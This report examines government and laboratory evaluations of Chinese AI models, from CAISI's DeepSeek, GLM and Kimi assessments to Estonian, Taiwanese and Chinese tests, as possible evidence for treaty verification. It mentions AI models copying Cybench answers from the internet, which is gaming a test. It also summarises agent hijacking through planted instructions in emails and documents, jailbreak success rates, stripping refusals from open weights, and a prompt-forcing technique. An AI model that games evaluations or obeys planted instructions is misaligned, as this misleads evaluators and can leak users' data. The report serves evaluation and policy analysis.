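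The lag can differ even within one subject. The British AI Security Institute found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about level with an American model from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks, but about level with one from November 2025 on a different set of cyber tests. An agreement that allowed each country to stay within, say, six months of the other would have to specify the tests and their weights as well as the number of months.

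### GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, is the most favorable in the series to a Chinese developer. CAISI judged that no open-weight model from any country was likely to have been more capable when GLM-5.2 was released.

CAISI matched GLM-5.2's overall capability with that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber capability with that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. These dates imply lags of about six and four months, though CAISI did not give a lag in months this time.

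CAISI's estimate of China's lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but some of this apparent progress may come from a change in tests. The GLM-5.2 report had no test of abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects. On the seven benchmarks outside cyber that CAISI listed for both models, their scores differ by about two points at most, which is within the margins of error. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with one from December. GLM-5.2 did do better on cyber tasks.

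To get the best out of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt format that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, without which the scores were 5 to 10% lower. It also reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to check that it had set the model up correctly. On programming, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

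The security results were very different from those of 2025. CAISI tried to hijack agents through emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation. None of them worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps generating new attacks and refining them against a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second experiment covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

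CAISI also sent the model 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak. The requests and scoring differed, so the two results don't give an exact measure of the improvement, but those differences are unlikely to explain all of such a large change.

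GLM-5.2's safeguards still had a large gap. The model never refused any of the 10 ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, in runs of up to 300 messages. In these tasks, an agent gets a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser and has to build a working attack on it. The model seems to have learned to recognize requests that sound criminal, but these tasks have no criminal framing. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

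CAISI also warned that anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can edit them to remove its refusals. Tests that use prompts therefore measure only the easiest route to misuse. GLM-5.2's good results on jailbreak tests are better evidence of how carefully Z.ai trained it than of how safe it would be if a determined attacker had the weights.

### Testing with safeguards off and on

The report on GLM-5.2 also states what protections the American models had during the tests, which NIST's press release on DeepSeek did not. A model has two kinds of protection. *Model-level safeguards* are the refusals it learned in training. *System-level safeguards* are filters that the company runs around the model, such as a classifier, which is a separate program that screens requests and answers.

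For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, but for the hijacking and jailbreak tests it used the public versions, which have those safeguards on. In all the tests, it left model-level safeguards in place and added no filters to the Chinese models.

A capability test is meant to find the most a model can do. If a filter blocks a hacking task, the model scores zero on it, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model lacks the skill. A security test is meant to find what an attacker could get from the product in use, which includes the filter.

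The capability tests compared the models on nearly equal terms, because none had filters. The security tests compared an American model with its filters to a Chinese model without any. This comparison is fair for a company choosing between a closed American service and a Chinese model that it will run itself without further protection. But it does not show whether American developers train their models to be safer, since the filters may account for much of the difference. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own online service, which may also have filters.

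Readers could also combine the two sets of results wrongly. The version of GPT-5.5 that scored 40.7% on ExploitBench is not available to ordinary customers, while the jailbreak results come from the version that is. Charts of these results would show the American model at its most capable and at its safest, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask for a note on each chart saying which version was tested.

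A verifier would have to make the same choice for each rule in an agreement. To check a limit on dangerous capabilities, it would need to test with the filters off, because someone could steal the model or find a way around the filters. It would need the developer's help to do this if the weights are not public. To check a rule against releasing unprotected models, it would need to test with the filters on.

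### Kimi K3, tested jointly with the United Kingdom

Later that month CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, a week after the model's release, and covers only hacking.

One test was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. The steps get longer and more specialized, as TechInformed points out, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than 17/32 of the work.

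Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of 10 attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Because the simulation had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, success there is weak evidence that it could attack a well-defended network.

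The other test was the full ExploitBench, with 41 flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Scores include credit for partial progress. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. This difference is more informative than the percentages because an attack that stops halfway may be of little use to a criminal.

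GLM-5.2's 24% differs from the 21.4% in CAISI's report on that model, dated two weeks earlier. The evaluators did not explain the change, which does not affect the ranking.

Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is also less certain than those of other models, because it comes from ExploitBench alone. UK AISI and CAISI ran fewer tests than usual "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". Moonshot did not plan to publish the weights until July 27, so the evaluators could not download the model as CAISI had done with GLM-5.2. They did not say how they accessed it. If they used Moonshot's service, the company could have seen the questions and applied filters, though the evaluators report that Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

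The Decoder proposed that distillation, training a model on another model's answers, might explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks and poorly on these. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from it would contain few examples of that skill. The theory fits the results, but so does the simpler explanation that Moonshot had not concentrated on hacking. Neither institute tested for distillation.

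### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributed all of the improvement to further training. In two months, Z.ai had overtaken the model that CAISI had just assessed without building a new base model, which shows how quickly a rating can go out of date.

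CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on September 17, apparently the latest in the series. Its main finding was that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, noted this finding twelve days later.

Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to do in the spring, and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was testing its own product, so there is good reason to want others to repeat the result. The result also differs considerably from CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests under public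 jailbreaks. The newer model's safeguards may be easier to bypass, or Anthropic's techniques may have been closer to the unframed tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused.

That November, in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited CAISI's finding alongside Anthropic's and wrote that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. CAISI's finding is not enough to support this, since the best open-weight model could still be far behind the best closed one. Anthropic's comparison does support a shorter lag, since the two announcements were about four months apart. But Barry estimated a longer lag for the same model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

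### Changes in content and tone

The subjects that CAISI covered changed from one report to the next.

| Model | Published | Capabilities | Cost | Hijacking or misuse | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
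| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber only | No | Refusals only | No |

The language became much drier, and none of the reports on the next four models contains anything like Lutnick's statement about American dominance. The GLM-5.2 report describes Z.ai's founders, stock market listing and revenue, but omits that the company is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's own list of foreign firms subject to export restrictions. The House Homeland Security Committee mentioned Z.ai's place on that list in its foreword.

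CAISI also began putting findings that favor Chinese models at the top of its reports. In 2025, readers had to search the scores to learn that V3.1 beat an American open-weight model in most subjects. In May 2026, V4 Pro's lower cost was one of three key findings, and the July report opened with GLM-5.2's lead among open-weight models. This is partly because there was more to praise, but CAISI could have opened the July report by saying that GLM-5.2 trailed the best American models.

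CAISI also hedged more. It wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model and "appears potentially more robust" against attacks than its Chinese rivals, but stated without qualification that the model lagged behind the American frontier. Hedging the praise but not the criticism is mostly justified, though it could look like a double standard. The claim about open-weight models covers models that CAISI had not tested, and the gap to the American frontier was well outside the margins of error.

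CAISI dropped the test of Party narratives after December 2025, even though the Action Plan had specifically asked for this kind of test, and its reports do not explain why. Lack of space cannot be the whole reason, since CAISI devoted several pages of the GLM-5.2 report to what the model would and would not answer. Its last published censorship scores cover Kimi K2 Thinking and the models in the same chart, so CAISI has published no figures on whether V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 follows the Party line more or less closely than earlier models.

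## Assessments by other governments, including China's

Besides the United States and the United Kingdom, which tested Kimi K3 jointly, at least five governments have published or paid for findings on Chinese AI. Most used an intelligence service or cybersecurity agency, and most concentrated on DeepSeek. The Chinese government has warned about American models but does not seem to have published tests of them, although Chinese state-backed laboratories have.

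### Estonia and Sweden

*Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, a chapter of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's 2026 security report, describes the service's conversations with DeepSeek, in English and Chinese, about Estonian history, Estonia's relations with China, and Russia's war against Ukraine.

DeepSeek's answers were fairly neutral on older events, such as Estonia's restoration of independence in 1991, and more evasive on recent ones. It would not discuss a 2023 remark by China's ambassador to France that former Soviet republics have no effective status under international law. When the service asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticized China, DeepSeek described good relations and mentioned no criticism. Unnamed "Western AI systems" gave details on both subjects.

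The chapter's only figure is that about 80% of DeepSeek's answer to a question about Russia's attack on Ukraine consisted of official Chinese talking points, although the question had not mentioned China. This figure describes a single answer, so it is not comparable with CAISI's alignment scores, which are averages over many questions. The service also gives no model version, list of questions or number of repetitions.

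The chapter mentions no tests in Russian, which many Estonians speak at home, and this may have been a significant omission. An overview by CEPA, a Washington research institute, describes an audit by the non-profit Policy Genome in which DeepSeek's answers about the war were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details.

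The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign disinformation, funded *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues at the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media and propaganda. The study came out in the same week as the Estonian one, according to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views*. The authors alone are responsible for its conclusions, which are therefore not the Swedish government's official findings.

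The researchers tested models from ten companies, including some that developers outside China had built on Chinese models. All showed some "information guidance", the researchers' term for both withholding facts and shaping answers in Beijing's favor. *Hard propaganda* is a short, firm statement of the official line, while *soft propaganda* looks like an ordinary chatbot answer but plays down criticism or presents it as bias.

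The study used a technique called think token forcing. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers wrote the start of that reasoning for them. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3 a sentence about remembering what training had taught it to say about China, followed by the number 1. Qwen3 completed the list with rules such as staying positive and avoiding criticism.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model given the beginning of a list of rules will probably continue it whether or not it learned any rules. The comparison with other countries is more convincing. Axios reports that when Qwen was asked about another country's reputation, its stated aim was to be "neutral and objective" instead of positive.

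The study's appendix on methods also shows that nobody can properly repeat a test of "DeepSeek" without knowing the model's version and host, details missing from the Estonian chapter. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had almost no information guidance, while R1-0528 had some of the most, which agrees with CAISI's results. Answers also depend on where the model runs. On DeepSeek's own website, its models often refuse sensitive questions. Kimi K2 Thinking answers them in full on Moonshot's website but follows the official line more closely when a third party hosts it.

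Punctuation can change a chatbot's answer. NurAI, a chatbot for Muslim users in Malaysia and Indonesia built on a Chinese model, switched to hard propaganda about Taiwan when Colville and colleagues typed "it's own country" instead of "its own country". They asked a question three times only if they had reasonable doubts about the first answer, so they could have missed variation in the answers to other questions. The study also gives no overall scores, so it is better evidence that guidance exists than of how common it is.

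### Taiwan, South Korea and the Czech Republic

In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's top intelligence agency, published the results of tests on five Chinese apps. It had inspected the apps' data handling and model behavior with two law enforcement bureaus. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025) lists how many of 15 security indicators each app failed.

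| App | Developer | Indicators failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi | Alibaba | 11 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 10 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 10 |
| Yiyan | Baidu | 9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 8 |

The bureau used an existing standard for testing mobile apps, according to Taipei Times (2025), so developers could look up many of the requirements. But the results include no American or Taiwanese apps. Many popular apps ask for a user's location or collect details about the phone, so it is hard to tell how unusual the Chinese apps are without a comparison.

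The bureau assessed behavior on 10 more indicators, but the published account gives examples instead of scores. All five apps produced statements that Taiwan is not a country and is an inalienable part of China. They also avoided terms such as "democracy" and "human rights". The bureau concluded that the Chinese government censors and controls the models' data. The censorship is hardly in doubt, but the two governments themselves disagree about Taiwan's status.

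Four days later, a deputy digital minister told legislators that all government agencies were barred from using Chinese AI apps, as Taipei Times (2025) reported. Focus Taiwan had reported that the public-sector ban covered only DeepSeek.

A second Taiwanese body, the National Institute of Cyber Security, wrote 500 jailbreak prompts for *DeepSeek AI 離線下載模型資安測試報告*, its security report on DeepSeek's downloadable model. The model resisted only 20 to 32% of attacks that gave it the beginning of a harmful text to continue, 40 to 50% of those that disguised the request as a program to run, and 50 to 58% of those that asked it to play a role. The institute did not score any other model or explain what the ranges cover. It warned that the price might go up, a concern largely unrelated to jailbreaks, and strongly advised against using DeepSeek for anything.

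The Czech cyber agency, NÚKIB, tested only data handling. Its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) rates the threat as "High", a rating that operators of critical infrastructure must use in their own risk assessments. The agency relied on Chinese laws that require companies to help the intelligence services, technical analysis of DeepSeek's apps, and some classified information from partners. It found that the iPhone app sent some data unencrypted and used an outdated encryption method. One paragraph describes censorship and propaganda, but NÚKIB did not include it in the justification for the warning and reported no test of its own.

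NÚKIB exempted DeepSeek's open models if they run locally and cannot contact the company's servers. The Taiwanese institute, by contrast, judged the downloadable model riskier than the online version because it comes without added safeguards. Both conclusions can be right, because running a model locally keeps data away from China but does not stop a user from jailbreaking it. A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would not distinguish between these two risks.

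South Korea's National Intelligence Service examined both DeepSeek's data handling and its behavior in February 2025. It found that DeepSeek's answers changed with the language of the question, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kimchi Origin*. In Korean, DeepSeek described kimchi as a food that embodies Korean culture and history, but in Chinese it said that kimchi did not come from Korea. The service reported that ChatGPT and CloverX, a South Korean chatbot, gave consistent answers across languages. The service was the only one of these agencies to compare DeepSeek with a named model from its own country, though the published comparison covers only a few questions.

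Several of these governments also relied on one another. NÚKIB cited measures against DeepSeek in ten countries and territories, including Taiwan and South Korea, as a sign that the concerns were objective. Taiwan's security bureau reviewed foreign cybersecurity reports before its inspection, and the Taiwanese institute cited foreign tests in its conclusion. The similar warnings from five governments are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each government had reached its conclusion from its own tests.

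### China's warnings about American models

Chinese officials have published warnings, but searches of news coverage, the wider web and research preprints found no test of an American model's behavior published by a Chinese ministry or agency. The government may have such a test that it hasn't published.

In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about relay services, unofficial platforms that resell access to foreign models. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the ministry was worried about leaks and illicit trade in data. A month later, according to *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026), Beijing called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a security back door.

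That September the minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking capability. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. His first concern in the same article was that AI threatened China's political and ideological security. He worries that hostile forces will use AI to spread political rumors in China, much as American officials worry that Chinese models carry party propaganda.

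China is also developing an official safety benchmark. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that in July 2026 a research center under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to help design it. The benchmark is meant to cover 31 risks and six dimensions, including robustness (which covers jailbreak resistance), privacy and "value alignment". The announcement included no scores for any model, Chinese or foreign. The value alignment dimension could become China's counterpart to CAISI's test of party narratives, depending on whose values the center chooses.

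The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, runs an older testing program, begun in 2024, that covers only Chinese models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a July 2025 round of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, but left most of the results anonymous. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* had already noted that CAICT does not publicly attribute scores to companies. CAISI, by contrast, names the rival developers whose weaknesses it reports.

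### Chinese laboratories' tests of American models

The nearest Chinese equivalent to CAISI's reports comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Its first *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested nine American models, eight Chinese ones and one French one. The laboratory ran some of the tests on Inspect, software from the British institute.

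The laboratory sorted models into zones by risk. Crossing a *yellow line* is an early warning, and crossing a *red line* means development or deployment should stop. No model crossed a red line or the yellow line for hacking, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. CAISI's capability lag compares a model with a rival, whereas this method compares it with a fixed limit, which is closer to what a verifier would do.

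The report includes results that favor an American model. OpenAI's o4-mini beat DeepSeek's R1-0528 on six of the 11 capability benchmarks, lost on three and tied on two.

A later version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covered eight Chinese models and five American ones. The American models included Grok 4, whose developer CAISI had left out of its DeepSeek comparison. The hacking tests included Cybench, which CAISI also used. Four of the American models are closed, so the laboratory presumably used them through online services with the companies' filters on. CAISI had versions without those filters for its later capability tests, so the two bodies' scores may differ even on the same tasks.

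A Beijing AI safety institute and researchers from the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences tested 22 American and Chinese models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude models as the safest, with China's DeepSeek models and the GPT models level with them or close behind. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama were less consistently safe under attack. A version of DeepSeek V3.2 tuned for long reasoning also did badly, and was less safe than the ordinary version.

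The Beijing researchers ranked an American company first, a result they had no national reason to invent. Their ranking of DeepSeek next to GPT deserves more scrutiny, because CAISI had found DeepSeek's R1-0528 far easier to jailbreak than the American models. The Beijing team tested newer models on a much wider range of risks, which may explain the difference. It also released the benchmark, so American evaluators can check the results.

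Chinese researchers have tested an American model on party ideology. C-Eval, a set of exam questions compiled by university researchers rather than regulators, covers compulsory courses on Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought. The China Media Project found that ChatGPT scored higher on these subjects than a model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu. C-Eval marks answers that agree with the party as correct, but a high score shows only that a model knows the official line. CAISI tested whether a model repeats that line when answering open questions.

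### Which differences would matter to the judged state

| Body | Kind of body | Methods published | Own country's models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Technical office | Partly | Yes |
| Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service | Intelligence service | No | No |
| China Media Project, with Swedish funding | Private research group | Yes | No |
| Taiwan's National Security Bureau | Intelligence service | Partly | No |
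| Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security | Technical institute | Partly | No |
| South Korea's National Intelligence Service | Intelligence service | A few questions | Yes, one named |
| NÚKIB | Cybersecurity agency | Partly, some sources classified | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Yes | Yes |
| Beijing institute and Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research institutes | Yes, with the benchmark | Yes |
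| CAICT | Government-affiliated institute | Partly | Only Chinese models, mostly anonymous |

Published methods would probably matter most, because a state that can repeat a test does not have to trust whoever ran it first. China could rerun the public part of CAISI's tests on DeepSeek's weights, but it could not check the Estonian chapter this way and could do little except deny it.

An evaluator gives the rival state some evidence of impartiality if it puts its own country's models through the same tests. Estonia has no leading model to include, but its intelligence service could have named the Western systems and published their answers. The Shanghai and Beijing laboratories included Chinese models and reported some results that favored American ones.

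Whether an intelligence agency or a technical institute produced a report is a poor guide to its quality. Taiwan's intelligence agency compared five apps on the same 15 indicators, while its technical institute tested one model and told everyone to avoid it. But the type of organization would matter a great deal once a verifier needed to enter a data center or examine unpublished weights. Few governments would admit a rival's intelligence officers, and China has a similar reason to refuse CAISI, because the Action Plan assigns it intelligence tasks.

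The United States would have its own objection to CAICT, which withholds the names of China's high-risk models and so cannot show a treaty partner which of them break the rules.

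## The case that publishing such assessments disqualifies the evaluator

If the United States and China signed an agreement and CAISI reported that a Chinese company had broken it, officials in Beijing would have reason to reject the finding even if it was correct. They could point out that the White House had told CAISI which fault to look for in Chinese models, that CAISI never looked for the equivalent fault in American ones, and that outsiders cannot rerun some of its tests. They could add that the commerce secretary presented CAISI's first report as an American victory, and that members of Congress have used its findings to argue for restrictions on Chinese developers.

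The argument is that a finding is weak evidence for someone who can't check it and suspects the evaluator of bias. For example, a Chinese ministry might put the chance that a private company has broken the rule at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. If it believes that a neutral evaluator would report a violation in 95% of cases where there was one and in 5% of cases where there was none, a report from that evaluator multiplies the odds by 95/5, or 19, and raises the ministry's estimate to 83%. If it believes that CAISI would report a violation in 95% of real cases but also in 60% of the others, CAISI's report multiplies the odds by only about 1.6 and raises the estimate to 28%.

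The 60% figure is a belief about CAISI, and the complaints matter to the extent that they justify it. A government that already knows it has broken the rule learns nothing from the report, but it can offer other countries CAISI's history as a good excuse.

### Hartford's essay on the DeepSeek report

Much of the material for this argument comes from Eric Hartford, a developer who called CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He was writing about open-source software and did not discuss treaties. He also discloses a stake in the subject, since he makes "uncensored" models such as Dolphin and would be hurt by general suspicion of open-weight models with weak safeguards.

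Hartford's main point is that CAISI found no backdoors, spyware or data theft in DeepSeek's weights. NIST did not claim to have found any, and its press release mentions none, so Hartford is mostly answering the alarm he saw online after the report came out. He also objects to the label "adversary AI". In the release, that wording appears in Secretary Lutnick's statement and the summary of CAISI's mandate, but not in the key findings.

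Hartford then accuses NIST of blurring three ways of using DeepSeek: through the company's own service in China, through another company's servers, and on the user's own computer. The distinction is important, and NIST should have drawn it in the release, but it does not weaken the security results because CAISI ran the weights itself. Hartford invites readers to run the weights with a network monitor open and see that the model sends nothing out. This check would miss agent hijacking. A model on someone's own machine that can read and send email may forward a login code to an attacker because a message contains instructions to do so.

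He attributes DeepSeek's poor results on jailbreaks to a smaller budget for safety training. That is plausible, but it doesn't make the models any safer. He also complains that CAISI did not test early American models such as GPT-3 for comparison. The comparison would have been interesting as history, but a company choosing a model in late 2025 was not considering GPT-3.

The essay also asks why CAISI left out other open models, naming Llama, Mistral and Falcon. Hartford argues that including them would have shown a weakness of open models in general. He overlooks that CAISI included gpt-oss, even though he calls that model "hilariously easy to jailbreak" elsewhere in the essay. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss was not clearly better than DeepSeek's models at resisting hijacking, which supports his argument, but it was clearly better at resisting jailbreaks, which contradicts it. Still, a single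 open model from the maker of GPT-5 is a small sample, so part of his complaint stands.

Hartford's complaint about cost is mostly wrong. He writes that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token (no methodology provided)", but NIST's 35% figure compares the cost of whole tasks, not tokens, and Ticong's account of the full report describes the method. Hartford would have been right about the methodology if he had been writing only about the press release, which omits it.

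An article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC raises a better objection. It cites a finding by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that DeepSeek had recently released newer models and cut its official prices by more than 50% without losing performance. If V3.1 cost $100 for a set of tasks and GPT-5-mini cost $65, a DeepSeek model at half V3.1's price would cost $50, assuming it used as much text per task. The finding that DeepSeek cost more may therefore have been out of date when CAISI published it.

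Hartford thinks the government published the report to protect companies that sell access to expensive closed models. His only evidence is the Action Plan and Lutnick's statement, and he labels his conclusions about motives as opinion. He asks readers to imagine China publishing a similar report about Meta's Llama, and predicts that Americans would call it protectionism. Beijing later did something similar when it described Claude Code as a security back door, though it published no test.

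### Instructions to look for a fault

NIST wrote in its release that the DeepSeek evaluation "responds to" the Action Plan, which had asked for a check on alignment with Communist Party talking points. In early 2025, before CAISI tested DeepSeek, bureaus in its parent department, Commerce, had also told staff they could not use DeepSeek on government devices, according to a Reuters report in The Citizen, *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. To a Chinese official, the September evaluation could look like a justification for a decision the department had made about six months earlier.

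The main objection is that telling an evaluator where to look does not determine what it finds. Every treaty verifier works from a list of violations to check for. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking was "relatively uncensored" in English, Spanish and Arabic, which was of little use to anyone campaigning against Chinese models.

This objection works well for tests with a clear outcome, such as whether an agent sent the login code, but less well for tests of party narratives, because someone had to decide beforehand which claims were misleading. Under a treaty, both governments would agree on the list of misleading claims, whereas the White House wrote CAISI's instructions alone.

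### Reports only on Chinese models

Under its original name, the office published two pre-release tests of American models, both conducted jointly with its British counterpart. Since it became CAISI, NIST's list of the office's publications has included individual assessments only of Chinese models.

American models take the same capability and security tests in these assessments. CAISI has also checked both countries' models for cheating. According to NIST, its review of Cybench transcripts found that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had copied answers from the internet, while none of the three Chinese models had. The number of attempts varied between models, so the results are not a ranking, but an office that wanted to find fault only with China could have withheld them.

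The charge is therefore false for the capability and security tests, but true for the questions on political slant. Hartford's complaint that "only Chinese bias counts as a security risk" is fair, because a model that repeated Washington's position on every dispute would have scored very well on CAISI's questions. CAISI could have added questions on which independent historians or lawyers dispute the US government's position, and scored all the models on both sets.

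An agreement on dangerous capabilities would probably not cover political slant, so this flaw need not carry over into verification, but the way subjects are chosen could. A weakness in a Chinese model is published in a report named after the developer, while a weakness in an American model appears as a column in the same report's tables. A verifier that chose its inspections this way would find violations mainly on one side, even if each test was fair.

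### Tests that outsiders cannot repeat

Hartford dismisses CAISI's private benchmarks as "advocacy research" because nobody else can reproduce the results. This objection is strong because DeepSeek can't find out whether a question was faulty, whether the scoring missed a correct answer, or whether the software around the model suited American models better.

CAISI responds that secrecy keeps developers from training on the questions, and that most of its benchmarks are public anyway. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, NIST described only two of the nine benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, as held out. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-governmental organization.

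DeepSeek could rerun most of CAISI's evaluation, but not the ARC-AGI-2 or PortBench tests, which accounted for much of the shortfall in its rating. Under CAISI's weighting by subject, ARC-AGI-2 carried 20% of the weight and PortBench 10%. They were also two of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points.

CAISI has since become more open about its methods. NIST's text shows that CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has margins of error on its charts and appendices on how it made them. These help an outsider judge whether the method is sensible, but they don't help a developer who suspects that a particular private test went wrong. That kind of dispute is the most likely to follow a finding of non-compliance.

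### The announcement of a national victory

Lutnick's statement that "American AI dominates" helped the case against CAISI more than anything in the test results did. Hartford concludes from it that the report is "industrial policy, not neutral evaluation". NIST updated the release in November 2025, and the statement is still near the top.

A defender of CAISI can answer that a politician's boast doesn't change a score. The evaluators warned readers about the limits of their work, and no similar boast accompanied the assessments of the next four models. These are good reasons to trust the scores, but after a serious finding under an agreement, the secretary who runs the department could again announce the result in his own words. If he described an ambiguous result as proof of Chinese cheating, Beijing would have to respond to the accusation whatever the technical report said.

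### Use of the findings in bans and restrictions

CAISI's findings have entered the American debate about banning Chinese models, but most of the bans have other origins.

| Date | Measure | Known link to CAISI's findings |
|---|---|---|
| By February 2025 | Texas, New York and Virginia restrict DeepSeek on state devices; members of Congress propose a federal ban | None, because CAISI had not yet tested DeepSeek |
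| By March 2025 | Commerce Department bureaus ban DeepSeek on their devices | None, for the same reason |
| September 2025 | Rep. LaHood seeks more votes for the federal ban | He cites the DeepSeek report |
| July 2026 | The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) orders civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek | No known citation |
| November 2026 | Two House committees recommend wider restrictions on Chinese models | They cite the finding on GLM-5.3 |

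The early state bans arose from worries about data and Chinese government influence. New York's governor cited surveillance and censorship, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The proposal for a federal ban came the same month, according to Fortune's *A new bill would ban DeepSeek from government devices* (2025).

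Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, had already introduced that bill with the Democrat Josh Gottheimer when CAISI's report came out. He used the report to promote the ban, telling Axios he hoped it would win more support for the bill and for "any future legislation to ban harmful AI programs". Divyansh Kaushik of the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that Chinese models were "like Huawei on steroids", referring to the Chinese telecommunications company whose equipment the United States has spent years removing from its networks.

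DHS issued its order on July 24, 2026, and made it public that October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order's footnotes include DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and a security company's analysis of the iPhone app. Bot Mutiny names only some of the sources, and CAISI is not among them. Rep. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, credited his committee's investigation in a statement on the order and did not mention CAISI (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

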